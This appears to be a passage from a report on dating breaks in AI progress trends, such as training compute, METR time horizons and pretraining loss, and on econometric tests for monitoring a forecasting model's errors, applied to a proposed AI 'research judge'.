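In this example, the judge loses 3 points from ordinary ageing. The change of method lowers its result by 1 more point within directions and 38 more between them. If the judge had lost about the same in all four cells, a relative shift would be a poor explanation.

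A score of 35% could mean that the judge's preferences had reversed, but a confused judge could get the same score under the both-orders rule. The researchers should therefore count separately the pairs on which the judge picks the wrong paper in both orders. They should also train a second judge on the same number of papers from after the break and give it the same test, as Gong and colleagues did with their recent judge (though with more articles). The second judge's score would show how accurate a judge could be on that test.

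One break is only one event, so the researchers should repeat the experiment on others, such as image recognition after 2012 and protein structure prediction after 2020. Suppose they tested five breaks, and each time the judge's loss was larger in the field with the break than in the comparison field. If breaks made no difference and either field were equally likely to show the larger loss, the chance of this result would be 1 in 32.

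If researchers choose as breaks only methods that went on to succeed, the new method will usually beat the old one in the test pairs, and a judge that always preferred novelty would do very well. The experiment should also include methods that attracted great interest and then faded, such as capsule networks, which excited image recognition researchers in 2017 but never replaced the standard designs.

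## Historical series: dating breaks in machine learning progress

Researchers can test a research judge across a break only if they know when the break happened. Long records of which research directions succeeded are scarce, but several series track how fast AI systems have improved, and analysts have searched them for breaks. They mostly look for changes in slope, because these series keep rising or falling. The theory of location shifts still applies, because a change in slope is a shift in average progress per year.

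### How analysts date a break

A jogger runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres in her first five weeks, and then 8, 11 and 14. The best single straight line through these eight points rises by 1.8 kilometres a week. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is the usual sign of a bend. An analyst who suspects a bend fits two lines joined at a date $\tau$:

$$y_t = a + bt + c \max(0, t - \tau) + e_t$$

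The slope is $b$ before $\tau$ and $b + c$ afterwards. The analyst tries every plausible $\tau$, fits the other numbers by least squares for each one, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the jogger, that gives $\tau = 5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, with no error. If the series might also have jumped, the analyst adds a term that changes the level at $\tau$.

A bent line never fits worse than a straight one, because it has more freedom, so a better fit alone proves nothing. The usual remedy is to charge for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives each curve a score of

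$$n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lowest score wins. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the date. With 100 points, the bent line wins if it cuts the squared errors by 9%. With 13 points it has to cut them by a third, and with six points by 45%. Even this charge may be too small, because a search over many dates has many chances to find a bend in random noise.

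Analysts can also compare the curves on points they held back. After six weeks, the straight line predicts 8.3 kilometres for the jogger's seventh week and the bent line predicts 11, which is what she runs. But if the sixth week had been a single long outing and she had gone back to 7 kilometres in the seventh, the bent line would have done much worse.

### Training compute and time horizons

The oldest well-known break is in the computing power used to train AI systems. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) used data on 123 systems and put the start of the fast period at around 2010, with a doubling time of about six months,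 compared with about 20 months before. The first published estimate therefore came six to eight years after the break, and analysts were still revising the doubling time by nearly a factor of two a decade after it.

That lag overstates how long researchers took to notice the change. Many saw within a year or two that large neural networks trained on graphics chips were winning competitions, but measuring the change in the trend took until 2018.

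METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% probability. In its first report, in March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the report also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported this. In 2026, METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models. Someone who still assumed a seven-month doubling would have expected the horizon to become 3.3 times as long in a year, when it was becoming about ten times as long.

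In between, the evidence for a break had looked weaker. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically. By those figures, progress in 2024 was only slightly faster than in earlier years. A reader in August 2025 could reasonably have concluded that METR's note had been a false alarm, or that the speed-up had only just begun.

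The way METR measures tasks could also have produced the bend. METR bases a task's length on how long people needed to complete it, and those times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had more skilled people do the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

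In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. By METR's original estimates, the leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale. But the trend stayed fast after the best models had passed 30 minutes, where the scale should have slowed it down again, so the scale is a poor explanation for the whole change.

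### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough attempt to find a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which used four measures of capability. The first was METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. The second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The other two were indexes that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

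An index like this has to put models on one scale even though they took tests of different difficulty. For mathematics, Epoch AI assumed that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The fitted $\theta_i$ is the model's score. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each series.

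| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint if BIC prefers them | At most one break, at an unknown date |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
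| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite at date $t_0$ |

Reasoning models are those that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the first appeared in 2024.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to an early stretch of the series, predicted everything after it, added one more observation, and repeated the process. Its main score was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon it chose in advance. It prepared the data in four ways, because a lab that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. It also dropped single observations or blocks of them to check whether the best-scoring curve changed.

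Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The exception was WeirdML, where a single line predicted best. Progress there may have stayed steady because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break, and not finding one is only weak evidence that progress was steady.

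The study is better evidence of acceleration than of a break. Five of its eight curves accelerate smoothly, without a break, and Epoch AI reports that for any single measure several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the best curve. If progress accelerated smoothly, a forecaster who had found the right curve in 2023 could have kept using it, but a break in 2024 would have made every curve fitted in 2023 wrong.

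The winner also benefited from hindsight, because although the rolling test kept later scores out of each forecast, the idea of sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning came from knowing how things had turned out. The three measures aren't independent confirmations either, since they score many of the same models on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

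### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The newest case concerns pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the standard score, called log-perplexity or loss, for which lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two such tokens, its loss is $(0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04$.

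On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and proposed loss as a measure that AI companies could share when they agree on safety limits. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis of 13 models, scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined lines, leaving out an unreleased model, and the best fit placed the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

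By mid-November the gap between the two lines had grown to about 0.10, which is four and a half years of progress at the old pace. An outsider who had somehow known the old trend would have seen a clear forecast failure within nine months.

The date of the break and the fall in loss are more certain than the ratio of the new slope to the old. METR puts the ratio between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend, because the old slope is so close to zero. If the old slope were 0.039 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4, and if it were 0.016, nearly 10. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came almost three years apart, and that the decline began with GPT-5.3. He also worries that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a passage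 that used to make 110 tokens now makes 100, an equally good model has a 10% higher loss per token. That would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was, but it wouldn't create the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the held-out sample was small.

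#### The backlog reading

A simpler explanation for the bend is that OpenAI stalled and then caught up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and recalls its president describing a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the bend reflects delayed gains arriving together. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

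At 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 from February to mid-November. If that drop combined two years of stored-up improvements with nine months of new ones, ordinary progress was about $0.12/2.75 \approx 0.043$ a year. This rate seems plausible. It is double the slope measured before 2026, as one would expect if a stall had held that slope down.

The two readings give different forecasts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. If the backlog is used up, the best model a year later should be at about 0.72, but if the new slope is permanent, it should be near 0.61. The unreleased model that METR left out has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 lower than Astra's. That gap is eight months of progress at the slower pace or two months at the faster one. Since companies often hold a model for a few months before releasing it, the gap slightly favours the faster pace,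 but it would also fit a backlog that hasn't run out yet or a bigger model.

#### Anthropic's curve

A second company's data might have settled the question. Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. The losses below come from a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the yearly rates are calculated from those losses.

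| Period | Loss at start and end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.313 → 0.295 | 0.020 |
| February to June 2024 | 0.295 → 0.279 | 0.048 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 → 0.279 | 0 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 → 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 | 0.250 → 0.225 | 0.043 |

The loss fell about twice as fast after April 2026 as it had on average over the previous three years. But it fell even faster for four months in 2024 and then stayed flat for eight, so seven fast months are weak evidence of a new trend. The last row also ends with an unreleased model, and dating that model by its eventual release would make the slope gentler. METR thinks Anthropic's loss probably began falling faster in 2026, though this is less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This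 gives some support to the backlog story, since Anthropic had no long stall and shows a smaller change in slope.

#### Why other measures show no break in 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends at the time of the break in the loss of OpenAI's models, although one would expect benchmark scores to speed up if the models suddenly got much better at prediction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of December 5 on this mismatch. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, such as a long chain of reasoning. That skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves.

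Kaplan gives figures that fit the early part of this account. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet on Anthropic's version of the ECI they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

But the explanation works only if the gains from longer outputs also slowed in 2026, just as the gains from prediction rose. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year, 12 from better use of output and 3 from better prediction. If the two contributions changed to 5 and 10, the total would show no break. A company could cause such a swap by moving staff and computing power from one kind of work to the other, but otherwise it would be quite a coincidence. METR offers the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less strictly than its reports.

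### Different dates in different labs

A series for the whole industry follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide when each company's trend changed. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist split the ECI by company. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models accelerated and then took the lead. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up.

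An invented example shows why the second break is hard to find in the combined series. If OpenAI's yearly gain rises from 8 points to 16, and Anthropic's later rises from 9 to 18, the industry's best score rises by about 9 points a year at first, then by 16, and finally by 18. Both companies doubled their pace, but the combined series has one obvious break and one that is barely visible.

The dates of the breaks also provide evidence about their causes. Many people attribute the 2024 break to reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic's later break to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that the later break could be the same change reaching Anthropic a year later. If agents had caused a second doubling in the pace of progress, the companies should now be moving at four times the original pace, and they aren't. This argument is strong for OpenAI, but for Anthropic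 it rests on a few noisy data points, and a single doubling would look the same whichever cause produced it.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted Anthropic's scores from an earlier METR report, which made clear how few points there are. METR had described the change as a roughly doubled slope. When dprkay allowed for a one-off jump with Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, the slope afterwards was only 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later made it 1.69 times. A line through the medium-sized Opus models alone was steeper than the line through the Mythos models. That difference can't last long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay still thinks that progress has accelerated, but also lists the possibility that the apparent acceleration is all noise.

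### How long recognition took

The table gives each break with the date at which outsiders first had published evidence for it.

| Series | Estimated break | Published evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2010–2012 | 2018, revised 2022 | 6–8 years |
| METR time horizon | 2024 | Flagged March 2025, supported 2026 | About 1 year to flag, 2 to support |
| ECI, best model of any company | Mid-to-late 2024 | By April 2026 | Under 2 years |
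| ECI, Anthropic's models | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 | About 1 year |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

The lags appear to shrink from several years to nine months. Part of this decline is real, because companies now release models every few months instead of every year or two, and several organisations track them full time. Far fewer people were looking for the Great Moderation, and economists took about fifteen years to publish its date.

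But the table exaggerates the improvement, because it can only include breaks that people have already found. If a break in 2025 takes six years to recognise, it won't appear in such a table until 2031. The recent entries are also the most likely to be withdrawn. The change in training compute has held up through a decade of new data, but the change in OpenAI's loss has been open to public scrutiny for less than a month.

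The nine months in the last row also depend on who was observing. OpenAI could measure the loss of each model as it finished training, so its staff may have known of the change months before anyone else, and the nine months were mostly a delay in publication. A research judge built inside such a company could learn from those measurements, which would be unavailable to a judge trained on public papers.

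### From the pace of progress to the choice of research

All of these series measure how fast the field moved, whereas a research judge has to identify which directions are worth pursuing. A break in pace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shift in the relative value of directions. Two directions can swap ranks while average progress stays the same, as the theory of rankings showed. Average progress can also jump while the ranking stays the same. Suppose that each project in direction A adds 10 units of progress and each project in direction B adds 4, and that the field moves from one-fifth of its projects in A to four-fifths. Average progress per project rises from 5.2 to 8.8, which looks like a large break, but A was the better choice throughout, so a judge that preferred A never needed to change.

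Getting from pace to direction requires attributing progress to particular kinds of work and dividing it by the effort that went into each, for the years both before and after the break. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the first of these steps. They gathered a published training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A change in the balance between the two in a particular year would be direct evidence of a relative shift, but six-year totals can't reveal one. They also don't account for effort. If five times as many projects had gone into data as into recipes, the average recipe project would have contributed more.

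Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier to make, rather than to more research, and gives reinforcement learning as the example. That would be a true rise in payoffs, and it would have favoured some directions over others. Epoch AI's results also suggest this, since the acceleration appeared where computers can check answers but not in WeirdML, though WeirdML's short record makes the contrast weak.

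OpenAI's capability scores and loss data come closest to showing a change of direction. Through 2024 and 2025 its capability scores rose quickly while its loss hardly moved, and in 2026 the loss fell fast. Under the backlog reading, pretraining research was producing good ideas throughout, but OpenAI couldn't get a large training run to use them. The data would then not show that reinforcement learning research was more productive in the earlier period and pretraining research in the later one. On this reading, a judge trained on the results of 2024 and 2025 would have learned to rate pretraining ideas too low, and its ratings would have been wrong even before the break.

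## Statistical tests that monitor a model's own track record

Tracking a research judge's own errors is a more direct way to check whether it has gone wrong than tracking the pace of progress in its field. Econometricians have tests that need little more than a forecaster's errors. These tests require no theory of what changed and no access to the model's internals, so they suit language models, which have billions of weights that nobody can test for a break one by one.

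*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) shows that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. This is a reason to test the errors instead of the coefficients, even for small models. For example, if an ice cream seller forecasts the same sales every day, ignoring the temperature, the forecasts will get worse when the weather becomes more variable. This happens even if each degree still adds ten sales, so the coefficient hasn't changed. A coefficient can also change without affecting accuracy if another change offsets it.

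### Surprise losses and forecast breakdowns

A loss is a number for how bad a forecast was, such as its squared error. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2009, define the surprise loss as the loss on a new forecast minus the average loss on the data used to fit the model:

$$SL_{t+1} = L_{t+1} - \bar{L}_t$$

If the model is as reliable as its past suggests, surprise losses should average about zero. The test takes the average over $n$ new forecasts and scales it:

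$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ estimates how much the numerator would vary by chance. A test statistic above 1.645 signals a forecast breakdown at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because forecasters are rarely concerned about doing better than expected.

When a nearby office closed and the café's takings fell, the average squared error of the owner's model rose from 1 to 5, so the average surprise loss is 4. With 100 weeks of old data and 25 weeks of new data, $\hat\sigma$ is about 4.7 and the statistic is $5 \times 4 / 4.7 \approx 4.2$, far above the limit.

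Overfitting also produces surprise losses. Fitting a regression means choosing the coefficients that make the errors on the old data as small as possible, so those errors tend to be smaller than the errors on new data. With $k$ coefficients, $m$ observations and noise of variance $s^2$, the average squared error is about $s^2(1 - k/m)$ on the old data and $s^2(1 + k/m)$ on new data. The expected surprise loss is therefore about $2s^2k/m$ even if nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this amount from the average surprise loss before scaling it.

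They checked the correction on 5,000 artificial series that contained no break. For each series, they fitted a model with two coefficients to 50 observations and then made 150 new forecasts. A sound 5% test should give false alarms in 5% of the series.

| How the forecaster refits the model | False alarms, uncorrected | False alarms, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 10% |
| On the latest 50 observations | 49% | 7% |
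| On all observations so far | 13% | 7% |

The moving window does so badly without the correction because most observations count first as new data and later as old data. Their noise largely cancels out of the average, leaving mainly the effect of overfitting.

This correction is for linear models with far fewer coefficients than observations, so it makes no sense for a research judge. Measuring surprise against the judge's loss on held-out pairs from the training years avoids the problem.

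The corrected breakdown test can keep false alarms low even when the behaviour of the explanatory variable changes. This matters a lot for research, where the mix of topics changes every year. In another simulation, Giacomini and Rossi used actual American unemployment figures as the explanatory variable and kept its relation to the outcome fixed. A standard test for structural breaks gave a false alarm every time because the behaviour of unemployment changed. The corrected breakdown test gave false alarms in 4–9% of cases when both samples had at least 100 observations.

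The breakdown test's main weakness is its lower power to detect a single lasting shift in the average, the kind of break that harms forecasts most. A simple test of whether the forecast errors average zero is better at detecting such a shift. But among the tests compared, only the breakdown test could detect a rise in variance.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend never refitting the model during such a test. Each refit brings data from after the break into the baseline period, which shrinks the difference the test is meant to detect. A laboratory that keeps retraining its judge should therefore also maintain a frozen copy only for monitoring.

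### A breakdown in inflation forecasts

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to the Phillips curve, a relation that economists use to forecast inflation from unemployment. They tried five versions of the model that differed in how many past months they used. For forecasts 12 months ahead, based on the figures available at the time, the test detected a breakdown in all five. If there had been no breakdown, the probability of a statistic as large as each of these would have been 0.2% or less. For forecasts three months ahead, the test detected a breakdown in only one of the five.

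The results were quite different with revised figures and a longer history, going back to 1948. This time the one-month forecasts broke down and the 12-month forecasts did not. The two exercises also used different training windows, so the revisions may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing a forecaster on revised figures may give a result that nobody could have reached at the time.

Giacomini and Rossi also looked for variables that predict surprise losses. The losses were related to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the US central bank set interest rates. They estimated that the model broke down while Paul Volcker ran the bank, from 1979 to 1987, but not under Alan Greenspan afterwards. The published version, *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009), also reports a breakdown and links it to inflation volatility and central bank policy.

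The link with volatility may come partly from how surprise losses are calculated. They tended to be larger when inflation had been calm over the preceding 20 years, and a calm period lowers the average loss that the formula subtracts. Banks that fitted their risk limits to calm years had the same problem.

If a model's forecasts break down only because luck plays a larger role, that is a reason to lower the model's stated confidence but not to replace the model.

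### Comparing two forecasters over time

Absolute accuracy can fall because the questions got harder. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions largely removes that problem. The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi (2010) introduced in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, makes the comparison over a moving window. For each date $j$, let $\Delta L_j$ be the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss. The statistic for a window of $m$ dates ending at $t$ is

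$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} \Delta L_j$$

The analyst plots $F_t$ against time, with critical lines above and below zero. The lines are further from zero than they would be for a single test, because this test covers many windows. If $F_t$ crosses the upper line, the model was better than the benchmark around that time, and if it crosses the lower line, the model was worse.

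Giacomini and Rossi used the fluctuation test to compare economic models of exchange rates with a "random walk", which here means always forecasting no change. Rossi gives a similar example for the pound and the dollar since the 1970s, in which the model forecasts the exchange rate from the difference between British and American interest rates. The model's average loss over the whole period was 0.0249, against 0.0245 for the random walk, and the usual full-sample tests found no significant difference. However, the fluctuation test showed that interest rates did improve the forecasts in the mid-1980s, but not after that.

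Averages can hide a bias in the same way. Rossi tested inflation forecasts by the US central bank and by a panel of professional forecasters, and found no sign of bias in either over the full sample. But the forecasts had been too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980, so the errors cancelled. The same test over moving windows clearly rejected the idea that the forecasts were unbiased.

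The results depend heavily on the benchmark. Rossi tested six predictors of US stock returns against a random walk, and five beat it at some point, but none beat the historical average in the same yearly data.

A long window averages over a break, much as the full sample does, while a very short one can make the test's false alarm rate differ from the intended 5%. Giacomini and Rossi offer a different test for a single large reversal, which tries every possible date for the reversal and can estimate when it happened. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying the standard tests for structural breaks to the loss differences instead.

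### Why monthly testing needs a widening limit

These tests all look back over a finished record. Someone relying on a forecaster wants to check it every month as results come in, but repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bank of England paper *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* explains that a 5% test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm only if it is done once.

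If each monthly test at the 5% level used new data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$ within a year and 95% within five years. Tests on an accumulating record share data, so this chance rises more slowly. With evenly spaced tests, it is about 19% after ten tests, 25% after twenty and 32% after fifty.

Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that someone who keeps repeating an ordinary test as new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually report a break that isn't there. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of $t$ random errors, divided by $\sqrt{t}$, usually stays small, but its largest swings grow very slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln t}$, and eventually exceed any fixed limit.

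The solution is a limit that widens faster than the swings. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, a draft on comparing models, give one for two forecasters who did equally well over an initial record of $T$ observations. At each later date $t$, the analyst adds up all the loss differences so far, scales the sum by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{t}$, and compares its size with

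$$c_t = \sqrt{2.7955^2 + \ln(t/T)}$$

The constant 2.7955 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 5%, however long the monitoring goes on.

| Length of the record | Limit for a single test | Limit for continual monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| $2T$ | 1.96 | 2.92 |
| $4T$ | 1.96 | 3.03 |
| $10T$ | 1.96 | 3.18 |

Most of the extra caution is built into the limit from the start, and the limit rises very little afterwards. This caution slows the detection of real breaks. The running total also includes the whole history, so a long period of equal performance dilutes a recent decline. Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and how long after monitoring starts the break occurs.

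### A monitoring design for research judges

The studies described earlier tested their research judges on later papers once, after the fact. None tracked a judge's errors month by month against a limit set in advance. The design below is only a proposal, based on the econometric tests.

The laboratory can score a judge that gives probabilities by squared error. If the judge gives the better idea a probability of 80%, its loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and if it gives 80% to the worse idea, its loss is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A judge that gives 80% and is right 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.16. If it keeps giving 80% but is right only 60% of the time, the average loss rises to 0.28, a surprise loss of 0.12. The logarithmic loss used in training is less suitable, because a single verdict that gave the better idea a probability of 0.1% would add as much loss as about 30 correct verdicts at 80%.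 The laboratory should also record plain accuracy, since a score well below 50% suggests reversed preferences.

As in the historical experiment proposed earlier, the monitor should score pairs within a research direction separately from pairs between directions. This produces two series, and either can trigger a false alarm, so each needs a stricter limit on its false-alarm rate, such as 2.5% instead of 5%.

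The most useful comparison is between the frozen judge and a copy that the laboratory retrains regularly. Both judge the same pairs, so harder pairs should lower the accuracy of both. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 pairs, with the retrained copy right on 75 of them and the frozen judge right on 45. If the pairs were independent and the two judges equally good, the difference of 30 would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the test statistic is about 2.7. That would be convincing in a single test but falls just short of the limit for continual monitoring.

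Pairs judged in the same month are not really independent, so treating each month's average as one observation is safer, though it leaves far fewer observations.

Because of label delay, the retrained copy may be just as wrong as the frozen judge soon after a break. A good second benchmark is to always pick the direction that did best in the latest complete results. This rule also has to wait for outcomes, but a single batch can change its pick, whereas a retrained judge's training data is still mostly older records.

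Together, the two kinds of test help to separate possible causes.

| Frozen judge compared with its old record | Frozen judge compared with retrained copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | About equal | Harder pairs, more luck, or a break too recent for retraining to reflect |
| Worse | Retrained copy is better | Outdated preferences or knowledge |
| Unchanged | Retrained copy is better | More training data, without a break |

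The laboratory should group verdicts by the month the judge made them, not the month the outcome arrived. Otherwise a single month's results would mix verdicts on last month's ideas with those on ideas from three years ago. A moving window of 12 monthly batches is short enough to show a change within a year or two, but too short for the standard critical lines to be reliable. The laboratory would have to work out its own critical lines by simulation, and fix both the window and the lines before looking at the results.

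Scoring a judge on only the results that have arrived so far is misleading, because early results are a biased sample. People often report successes quickly but keep trying to rescue failures. Suppose a judge recommends 100 ideas, of which 40 will work. If 80% of the successes but only 30% of the failures have results after six months, there are 32 successes and 18 failures, so the apparent success rate is 64% rather than 40%. Where failures show up first, the bias goes the other way.

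A stable bias would do little harm to monitoring, but the bias can change. If the laboratory started giving up on failures sooner, so that 80% of them also had results after six months, the apparent success rate would drop from 64% to 40%. The judge would appear to have become worse, although its recommendations were as good as before.

The laboratory can fix this by scoring every batch at the same age, for instance 12 months after the judgment, and reporting what share of ideas are still unfinished. If that share changes from one batch to the next, the batches' scores aren't comparable. The laboratory should also save each month's results as they stood at the time, as economists do with early estimates of output, so that tests of what it could have known don't include later corrections.

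Scoring at a fixed age doesn't remove all of the bias. Quick, incremental projects have more to show after a year than slow, ambitious ones, and early citations favour topics that many researchers already work on. If payoffs shifted towards research that takes three years to mature, 12-month scores might fail to reflect the shift or even count against the better ideas. Scoring a sample of batches again after three years would show how often the early winner is still ahead.

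If the laboratory tests only the ideas its judge recommends, it will never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. A judge that has started to undervalue a whole research direction could then have a spotless record, because nobody tests the ideas that would reveal the mistake. To find such mistakes, the laboratory has to test a few rejected ideas chosen at random. If it tests 20 ideas a month and reserves two places for them, it gives up a tenth of its capacity and gets 24 results a year.

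## Simulations: how little a few observations after a break reveal

A laboratory wants to learn about a break while few outcomes have arrived since it happened, and this is when statistical tests are weakest. Suppose that the average of a series shifts once, with $n_1$ observations before the shift and $n_2$ after it. If the observations are independent and their noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

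$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With 1,000 observations before the shift and five after it, this is $0.45\sigma$. Another 1,000 observations from before the shift would leave it at $0.45\sigma$, but five more from after the shift would cut it to $0.32\sigma$. A research judge's long record is therefore little help if only a few outcomes date from after the break.

### Known and unknown break dates

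The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test for a break at a known date in 1960. As Hansen (2012) explains in *Structural Breaks*, the analyst fits the model once to all the data, then separately to the data before and after the date. If the relation changed, the separate fits will have much smaller errors. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\text{SSE}_1 - \text{SSE}_2)/k}{\text{SSE}_2/(n-p)}$$

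Here $\text{SSE}_1$ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, and $\text{SSE}_2$ is the sum from the two separate fits. The number of observations is $n$, the total number of fitted coefficients is $p$, and the number of coefficients that may change is $k$.

Suppose the café takes 10, 11, 9 and 10 thousand pounds in the four weeks before the office closes, and 7, 6, 8 and 7 thousand in the four weeks after. The squared errors add up to 22 if we fit a single average to all eight weeks, and to 4 if we fit separate averages before and after the closure. This gives $F = 18/(4/6) = 27$, far above the 5% limit of about 6. If we had seven weeks of similar data before the closure and only one after, the same fall would give an $F$ of about 12.

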